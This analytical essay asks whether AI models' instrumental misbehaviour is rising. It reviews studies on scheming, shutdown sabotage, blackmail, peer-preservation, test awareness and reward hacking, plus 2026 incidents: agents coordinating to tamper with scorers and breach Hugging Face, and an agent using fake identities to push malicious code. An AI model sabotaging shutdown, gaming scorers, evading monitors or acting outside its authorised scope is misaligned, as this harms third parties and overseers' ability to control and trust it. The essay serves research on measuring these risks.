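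The rates are hard to interpret for two other reasons. AISI used another AI model to detect the cheating, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some. If newer models cheat in ways that are harder to detect, their true rates could be rising while the measured rates stay flat. AISI also found that models often described their cheating as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. If so, a model that understood the rules better could cheat less often even if it were just as willing to break a rule it knew about.

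### Two sizes of one model family

Comparing successive releases can't isolate the effect of scale, because the models differ in too many other ways. SchemeArena comes closer by testing two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the same 400 scenarios. Ruan and colleagues gave each agent an ordinary short task, such as fixing a login system. In some versions they added a long-term goal, such as keeping control of the system, and in others a hint about how to pursue it covertly.

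| Condition | Qwen3-8B schemed | Qwen3-32B schemed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal without a hint | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| Light hint | 99.5% | 98.9% |

Quadrupling the number of weights made no detectable difference. With about 400 scenarios, a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the second row could not have shown an increase because both models were already close to 100%. Most of these runs also gave the model a goal to pursue, so they provide little evidence about the goals it would adopt unprompted. The paper's figures for runs without a goal, pressure or hint range from 22% to 32% across the models tested, so the two sizes can differ by at most ten points in those runs.

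Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are much too high to use as estimates of ordinary behaviour. They kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it. They also tested Qwen3-32B on 50 scenarios without this filter. It never schemed when given no goal, pressure or hint, and it schemed in 2% of runs when the prompt only threatened to replace it. Adding a long-term goal raised the rate to 50%. The filter therefore explains much of the apparently spontaneous scheming, but supplying a goal had a large effect even without the filter.

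Qwen3-32B, but not Qwen3-8B, was among the four models used to choose the scenarios. This filtering should, if anything, have raised the larger model's rate of scheming relative to the smaller one's. The evidence that the larger model does not scheme more is therefore slightly stronger than the raw comparison suggests.

Qwen3-32B also judged whether each agent had schemed. Compared with human judgements, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it missed no case that people had labelled as scheming. These figures can all be true only if it labelled every run in the comparison as scheming, including the roughly 17% that people had labelled as not scheming. It did label some unfiltered runs as not scheming, but the comparison with people provides no evidence of how reliably it does so. If it labels too many runs as scheming, that could hide a difference between the two sizes.

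Other comparisons within model families have given little sign that larger models are more inclined towards instrumental behaviour. The two sizes of Qwen3 that Hoscilowicz tested responded similarly to a prohibition, and most of the larger models in the study by Migliarini and colleagues had lower self-preservation rates. In *Countdown-Code*, however, larger models learned reward hacking more readily from the same training. Size may therefore affect what a model learns from a flawed scorer more than how it behaves before such training. But all these models are much smaller than frontier models, and none of the studies gave them tasks lasting days.

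### GPT-6 Astra's conflicting results

Test results conflict most for OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test, informed by the incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

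AISI, by contrast, found more of this behaviour in a newer model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes simulated runs in which models attacked targets outside their task without being asked to. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2%.

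OpenAI counted how often a model went beyond its authorised target, while AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on ability as well as inclination. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of AISI's runs. Sol would reach 6.3% by succeeding about one time in five, and Astra would reach 29.2% by succeeding almost every time. The increase therefore doesn't prove that Astra was more inclined to attack than Sol. Greater ability is a plausible explanation, since Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its highest level of cybersecurity risk.

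However, ability can't fully explain the conflict with OpenAI's result. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs on AISI's tasks, so it must have attempted one at least that often. Its 0% on OpenAI's test therefore does not carry over to those tasks.

AISI tested Astra before release, and later training may have changed its behaviour. It also tested the model without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work. Removing them reveals more of the model's own behaviour but makes the result less representative of the released product. OpenAI's 48% for Sol also came from testing without production safeguards, so we can't use its comparison to estimate how often customers would have seen the problem.

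If Astra was trained on situations similar to those in OpenAI's test, a score of 0% would show that OpenAI had fixed a known failure, but would be weaker evidence about how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the change log, the revision clarifies which tests OpenAI built after training, and how its honeypot test, which checks whether a model takes a tempting but forbidden opportunity, relates to training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also warns in the revised card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

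That warning is especially important when the measured rate is zero. If OpenAI's test had 100 independent runs, a model with a true failure rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. That rate would be far below Sol's 48%, but an agent that carries out thousands of difficult tasks would still go out of bounds regularly.

OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work, which fits the drop in flags on internal coding tasks. But Astra was better at evading monitors when testers told it to try. It was therefore more able to misbehave undetected, even though it scored lower than Sol on most of OpenAI's measures of inclination to misbehave.

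In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The earlier Astra had scored 0% for this general kind of misbehaviour. GPT-6.1 was not necessarily worse, because OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests by 22 September and the two models may have been tested on different versions. But the result does suggest that the improvement in Astra had not permanently solved the problem.

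### Whether any single direction survives

No single direction survives these comparisons. OpenAI's models alone show rises, falls and changes too small to interpret:

| Older and newer model | What the test counted | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.1 Chat | Favouring its own role | 31.8% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-5.2 Chat | Favouring its own role | 20.3% | 61.3% |
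| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Attempted cheating | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempted cheating | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Completed attacks nobody requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Apollo Research's rerun is the best evidence for a general rise in instrumental behaviour, but it covers models only up to mid-2025 and can't distinguish greater ability from greater inclination. There is even less evidence for a general fall, since the most impressive drop comes from a developer's test of its own model, and AISI's results show that the improvement did not extend to every setting.

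The company that trained a model is a better guide to its behaviour than the model's age or capability. In the shortcut tests, the rate among capable models ranged from zero to about one run in six. AISI found a clearer difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than between successive models from either company. This favours the second view, although outsiders can't tell which parts of training caused the differences. The situation also matters, and blocking the honest route had the clearest effect on what models did. A forecast for the next model should therefore depend heavily on who trains it and how often it will get stuck in its work.

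Changes in the tests could still be hiding a real trend in inclination. To detect it, researchers would need to keep a private set of situations unchanged for several years, run each new model on them without external safeguards, and count attempts separately from successes. They would also need to report how often each model broke the rules after an honest attempt had failed, because better models will fail less often and so have fewer reasons to cheat.

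## Whether the tests measure strategy or react to the test

Researchers can count how often a model takes a forbidden step, but the count doesn't show why. The model may have been pursuing a goal, as the first view holds, or it may have misread its instructions, played a role the scenario suggested, or guessed that it was being tested. These explanations imply different trends. Misreadings should become rarer as models understand instructions better, while role-play should depend mostly on how closely a scenario resembles a familiar story. If models get better at recognising tests, the measured rate could change even if their behaviour in deployment stays the same.

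### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The best-known dispute over these explanations concerns shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments at Palisade Research, an American research group, in which each model worked on a set of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer running the model would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown or tamper with the script that carried it out. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, while Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never did.

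When the prompt also told models to allow the shutdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. Critics pointed out that the instructions conflicted, since a shutdown would stop a model from finishing the problems. Schlatter and colleagues then tried four clearer wordings, the strictest of which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when told to accept shutdown with the task unfinished.

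*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites results from a later Palisade study of 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown took priority over the current task left Grok 4 at 67%, and the strictest wording cut its rate to 2%. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. Where the instruction was placed may explain the conflict. In the 2025 experiments, models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which an application's developer writes, than in the user's message.

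Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the experiment to find out why models resisted. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown. Even looking through the computer's files counted as resistance, so Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted more often by their measure than by Palisade's. The table shows its results, each from 1,000 runs.

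| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

None of the 1,000 runs in each of the last three situations showed resistance, so the true rate in each is probably below 0.3%. The clarified wordings also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. They worked better than Palisade's wordings, perhaps because they explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown.

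A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced deletion, and should have resisted shutdown after finishing the task as well as before. The last two rows therefore count against a survival drive. One Palisade result points the other way, because warning a model that it would "never run again" increased resistance in every model tested. But a commenter on the post rewrote the instructions as scoring rules, which gave a model points for finishing the task unless a shutdown notice arrived, and for shutting down if it did. Under those rules, no model resisted in more than 2 of 100 runs with the same kind of warning. This fits the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. A member of the Palisade team has since agreed with Nanda that the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete the task.

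The behaviour is still instrumental despite that agreement. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its problems has the same kind of reason as Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown only to keep playing. One critic of the reanalysis made this argument and expected training on longer tasks to strengthen such reasoning. The critic added that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might prove useful. One of the two researchers replied that a model is much safer if it reliably obeys a clearly worded constraint than if it pursues its own goal across contexts.

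In the detour calculation, a clear instruction raises k, the loss the agent assigns to breaking the rule. For most of these models, it raised k enough to stop the behaviour. That supports the second view, but only for situations that the prompt's writer foresaw. Unclear instructions will not disappear as models improve, because two instructions are more likely to conflict in a longer task.

### Role-play of a familiar story

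In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, 16 models played "Alex", an agent that reads and sends a fictional company's email. Alex learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. In the main version, the prompt also tells Alex to serve American interests, a goal its replacement does not share.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79% and GPT-4o in 15%. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0% to 12%. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could produce harmful behaviour on its own, and the researchers saw no harmful behaviour when they removed both.

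Anthropic makes a fairly strong claim about motive, describing the models as "independently and intentionally" choosing harm after a calculation based on their own reasoning about their goals. It does not claim that the models would behave this way in ordinary use, and it knew of no such case in deployment. The researchers had removed the honest options, for instance by implying that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the board could not be reached. They admitted that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

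A sceptic would say that the scene reads like a thriller. In a story with a secret affair, a deadline and an unreachable board, blackmail is a likely next event, and a system trained to continue text may simply be writing it. Anthropic also ran the scene without a threat or a conflict, but this doesn't rule out the sceptic's explanation, because removing them also removes most of the plot.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. The paper argues that the earlier researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Similarly, a vivid transcript, such as the one in which an early Opus 4 forged legal documents, shows that the model can produce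 such behaviour, but readers easily take it as evidence of a settled character.

A 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, at two campuses of the University of California, tested models under less dramatic pressure. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that seven models each had to assess another AI agent or manage the files that contained it. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The prompt never asked the model to protect the other agent and, unlike many earlier tests, did not stress the importance of the task. The models learned about their past cooperation with the other agent from documents or stored memories.

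All seven models showed what Potter and colleagues call peer-preservation. Some protected the other agent by inflating scores, changing shutdown settings or copying its files to another server. In 99.7% of runs with an agent it had worked well with, Gemini 3 Flash disabled that agent's shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. The presence of another agent also affected how often models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs with a peer present and 1% of runs without one.

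Potter and colleagues claim less about motive than Anthropic did. They list four possible explanations: role-play, patterns copied from training data, an over-broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real preference for preservation. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does "not really know" why the models do it.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested some of these explanations by changing one feature at a time. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions. Models acting out a story about machines banding together against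 people should have misbehaved more often for the AI agent, so that story explains little of the effect. The models could still have been playing a loyal colleague or applying a general rule against causing harm.

Song replies to the sceptics that the practical consequences are the same whatever the mechanism. Her team also ran the file-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the files there too. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. He had to deal with the attack whether or not the agent was playing the role of an aggrieved programmer.

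This reply is convincing about harm but helps little with the forecast. If a story in the prompt triggers the behaviour, how often it occurs in deployment depends on how often ordinary work resembles that story. Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 suggests that such resemblance may be rare, at least for self-preservation. Kahn reports that scheming dropped to almost nothing once the prompts no longer stressed the goal, and that companies' real prompts almost never contain such wording. Peer-preservation occurred without that wording, so it may carry over to ordinary work more easily, particularly where one agent grades another.

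### What a model's written reasoning can show

One way to choose between these explanations is to read what the model wrote before it acted, as *Peer preservation in LLMs* did for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the transcripts with misbehaviour, the model wrote that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. This makes confusion unlikely in those runs, but it doesn't show that the stated reason was the real one.

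Models' explanations of their own behaviour call for caution. When Schlatter and colleagues asked models afterwards why they had acted as they did, many admitted to the sabotage and said they needed to finish the task. Others falsely claimed that their instructions had told them to disable the script. The researchers relied on these answers because OpenAI does not show outsiders its models' full chains of thought, but models can invent such explanations after the fact.

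Kimi K3 also cited more grounds for protecting the other agent when it reasoned for longer, which could mean that it had more motives or only that it wrote more. Migliarini and colleagues give firmer evidence that a model can make a decision first and find reasons for it afterwards. A model that cited switching costs in one role dismissed the same costs in the opposite role, which nobody could have detected from a single answer.

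Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning, and this problem is growing at OpenAI, which found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less reliable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning is therefore most useful when it shows wrongdoing. If a model writes out a plan to hide a change and then hides it, that is good evidence that it understood what it was doing, but the absence of such a plan from its chain of thought is much weaker evidence of innocence.

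### Models that suspect a test

Most measurements of evaluation awareness count how often a model says it suspects it is being tested. In Apollo Research's 2025 tests, models did so in under 1% of runs. During one reinforcement-learning run at OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model's size did not change, so training alone can raise awareness considerably.

Models in the same scene also differ greatly in how often they write that they might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory, each as an agent that had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote this in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, while no model from another company did so in more than 2.

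It is unclear whether a model's size consistently affects its awareness of being tested. To detect awareness that a model doesn't express, researchers train a probe, a simple program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that awareness rises predictably with size, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. But it left out the Qwen models because their patterns were anomalous.

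*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested that claim on 11 models from three families and found no uniform trend. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the internal signal of evaluation awareness varied irregularly with size or weakened as models grew. The signal also diverged from the models' outward behaviour, so neither can safely stand in for the other. The predictable rise depends on leaving out one family, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast about frontier models.

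Size may instead change how a model recognises a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six small models from three families. The smaller ones relied on the format of the prompt, while the larger ones more often reasoned about the situation. If this continues at larger sizes, researchers will gain less from improving the format of their tests and will need scenarios that stay plausible when a model reasons about them.

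Recognising a test can make a model misbehave less or more. When Anthropic had Claude decide whether its situation was real before acting, it misbehaved more in the runs where it concluded that the situation was real. Apollo Research and OpenAI similarly found in 2025 that models schemed less when their chains of thought showed more awareness of their situation, and that both ordinary reinforcement learning and anti-scheming training increased this awareness. But a model that takes a scene for a puzzle may break a rule because it thinks the tester wants it to. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro often wondered whether the real puzzle was to get around the shutdown. When it was instructed to allow shutdown, it expressed this suspicion in 89% of the runs in which it did not comply.

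The laboratory scene doesn't show whether suspicion makes Gemini 3.1 Pro more or less likely to alter the experiment. The model secretly altered it in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion, and in 4 of the other 8. One altered run more or less would change these shares by 8 or 12 percentage points, so the difference means very little.

### How the measured rate can move by itself

A simple formula shows why awareness matters for a trend. Let a be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, u the rate of forbidden behaviour when it doesn't recognise the test, and r the rate when it does. Then

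measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × r

Suppose the model breaks the rule 10% of the time in deployment, where it never suspects a test, and just as often in tests it doesn't recognise, so u is 10%. The table keeps this rate fixed and changes only how many tests the model recognises.

| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate if r is 1% | Measured rate if r is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
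| 20.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 22.0% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 28.0% |

The model's behaviour in deployment is the same throughout the table. Yet between the first row and the last, a laboratory would report that misbehaviour had fallen by four-fifths in the middle column and nearly tripled in the right-hand column.

The formula also limits how much of a fall in the measured rate awareness can explain. A rise in recognition from 2% to 20.6% lowers the measured rate by less than a fifth, even if the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. For awareness alone to produce the drop from 48% to 0% that OpenAI reported between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Astra would have to recognise essentially every run and never misbehave in those it recognised. That is possible, because models may recognise far more tests than they mention, but it is a much stronger claim than that models are becoming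 somewhat more suspicious.

### Designs that can still detect a trend

Matched versions of a scene, like those in *Instrumental Choices*, remain useful if both versions look equally like tests. Suppose that, in tests a model doesn't recognise, it takes a shortcut in 20% of runs when the honest route is blocked and 4% when it is open, but that it never takes the shortcut in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of them, the measured rates fall to 10% and 2%. The gap halves, but the blocked version still produces five times as many shortcuts as the open one. Researchers could therefore track that ratio across model generations to learn whether models respond more strongly to a shortcut's usefulness. The ratio would not show whether shortcuts had become more or less common overall.

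The paired roles that Migliarini and colleagues used can also expose favouritism that a model would deny if asked. They added a neutral role with no stake in the decision to separate favouritism from ordinary caution about upgrades. Describing the replacement as a continuation of the same model reduced the bias, while describing it as a competitor increased it. The design works better against rehearsed denials than against a model that recognises the test, since such a model could still answer both versions on their merits.

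Tracking the overall rate requires correcting for how often models recognise the test. Researchers could run each model in several versions of a scene, from crude to realistic, and measure how often it recognises each one as a test. In the middle column of the table, a line through the two points at 20.6% and 60% gives 10% at zero recognition, which is the correct answer. The method fails if the measure of recognition misses suspicion that the model doesn't voice, or if the more realistic versions also change how tempting the shortcut is.

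Another approach is to suppress models' recognition that they are being tested. Singh and Chaudhary removed cues from the prompt and also adjusted the models' internal activity. Across 200 prompts that had produced high awareness, the two changes together altered the models' behaviour in about 71% of cases and worked better than either alone. This may not work on a frontier model doing a long task. Adjusting internal activity could also change the inclination that researchers want to measure, so they would have to check that it does not change behaviour on ordinary tasks.

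The choice of scenarios can create a false trend even if no model recognises them. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for failures and refined the laboratory scenario against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A later model may do better partly because nobody searched for its weak points. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but a famous scenario is a poor measure of a model's general inclination. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to fix the scenarios before seeing any model's results, or spend the same effort searching for failures in each model.

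Replaying real work is probably the best way to detect a change in the overall rate of misbehaviour. A company can take a random sample of the tasks its agents have carried out, remove private information and give the same tasks to successive models, so that there is no invented story to recognise. OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is the closest published example. This method still requires reliable detection of misbehaviour, and the sample must be large because serious violations are rare in ordinary work. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a sample of 54,000 tasks would contain about five violations, too few to distinguish a modest rise from chance.

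## What agents did in long-running work in 2026

Most evidence on the way serious violations develop comes from incidents. Some incidents in 2026 lasted for days, and investigators could read what the agents had written along the way. Such cases can show the length and purpose of the forbidden plans that agents carried out, but not how often agents misbehave.

### Internal agents at four companies

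Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chains of thought. METR mainly examined whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

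According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary of the assessment, agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. About 25 of 44 misalignment incidents involved deception, and in 5 of them the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer review. One agent, described in an Anthropic system card, widened a confidence interval to make a cheated solution look plausible. The summary's figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

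Because the 16% is a share of successes, cheating also inflates estimates of ability. If agents appear to pass half of these long tasks and 16% of those passes involve cheating, they pass only 42% of the tasks honestly. Something had already gone wrong in all 44 cases, so the 25 out of 44 is not a rate of deception in ordinary work. Cheating on a hard task and then hiding it takes far less planning than running a secret deployment.

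METR expected the possible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came less than four months after the earlier assessment ended, and is early evidence on whether that forecast was right.

### How the attack on Hugging Face began

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those 700 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran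 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used an internal software store to communicate with one another in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the agents' messages, and let experiments restart the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

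The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one named flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, although nobody included impossible tasks on purpose. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

On 8 July, agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in the software store. One of them started leaving messages there, unaware that other agents had set up a message board using a different method about five hours earlier. Agents had also built message boards before OpenAI replaced the store. This repetition suggests that these models consistently tend to set up ways to message each other, at least when they are stuck and can find one another.

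### How hundreds of agents worked together

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the required data without breaking into anything. They didn't submit it because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the named flaw. OpenAI had no such check, so the calculated answer would have earned a perfect score. This mistake led to most of what followed, including the attack on an outside company.

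An agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board and became the main coordinator. It divided the work into replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the record of the agents' actions, and tampering with the scoring. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents also appointed owners for shared files and let one another veto risky steps. These arrangements sometimes failed. For example, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

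Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, or that expected to fail anyway because their transcripts showed they had already seen the calculated answer. Some agents agreed, and a few of these crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, but it fits Bostrom's exception for software with many copies. Others weighed the odds and declined. One dropped a plan to tamper after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk above 20%, the same kind of comparison as in the detour calculation.

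On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left other projects to help. METR found that over 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. The agents moved through internal systems and shared private database records on the board. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

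Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Activity dropped, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The episode partly supports the forecast of more robust rogue activity, since the group formed without permission and kept going for days. But the group shrank sharply when one batch of runs ended, so it still depended on OpenAI to keep running the agents.

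### Why the agents joined the attack

Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later examined 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and found that slightly more of them were interested in how the scorer worked than in the answers.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
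| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The main one was the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. These categories overlap because a record of another attempt could also show how the scorer worked, and in either case the agents were trying to pass the test. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and did not have time to check the labels carefully.

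Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its "peers" were attacking too. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents were oddly inconsistent about what they would refuse to do. When one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had found both the credentials and the way into Hugging Face's servers. In the detour calculation, it assigned a high k to misleading a person by email and a much lower k to breaking into a company. An average level of rule-following would not show this difference.

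Agents also tried to deceive the scorer they imagined. At least 20% showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, although a few uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions.

The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. One researcher noted that the agents had sometimes worked with other agents during training, which might explain why they took orders from the board so readily. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. That would test the second view much more directly than comparing finished models does.

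### Fake identities in a UK government test

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the runs.

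| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one attempt by an agent running on Mythos 5 to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks therefore had an unsuccessful precedent on the live internet.

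One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. So the runs were not fully independent, and 9 out of 43 may overstate how often an agent on Mythos 5 would start something like this by itself.

The test settings made the behaviour easier. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and not told the agents to avoid social engineering. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within its permitted scope. These runs resemble the impossible ExploitGym tasks and the blocked routes that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed, so blocked routes can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

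### Whether the agents sought lasting power

One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called that attack "a major warning shot". The danger it points to depends partly on whether the agents were pursuing power or a higher score. The table compares the cases so far and adds one in which an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer.

| Case | Goal served | How far ahead the plan reached | Lasting power or the task | Whether agents took the setting to be real |
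|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on METR's long tasks | Passing a hard task | Apparently within one task | The task | Not established |
| Hugging Face | A passing score, for themselves or other agents | Several days, with each breach opening the next | The score, with control of computers as a means | Many recognised a real company outside their scope |
| AISI's test | Solving the challenge | Several linked steps, with a fallback when challenged | The task, though one agent left accounts for others | Mixed evidence |
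| Attack on the maintainer | Getting code accepted | A few steps | The task | Not established, though the setting was real |

At Hugging Face, agents with different tasks sought the same credentials and shared computers, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But their final goals were very similar, since they were all trying to pass the same kind of scorer. This makes their behaviour weaker evidence for the thesis than it would be if their goals had differed more.

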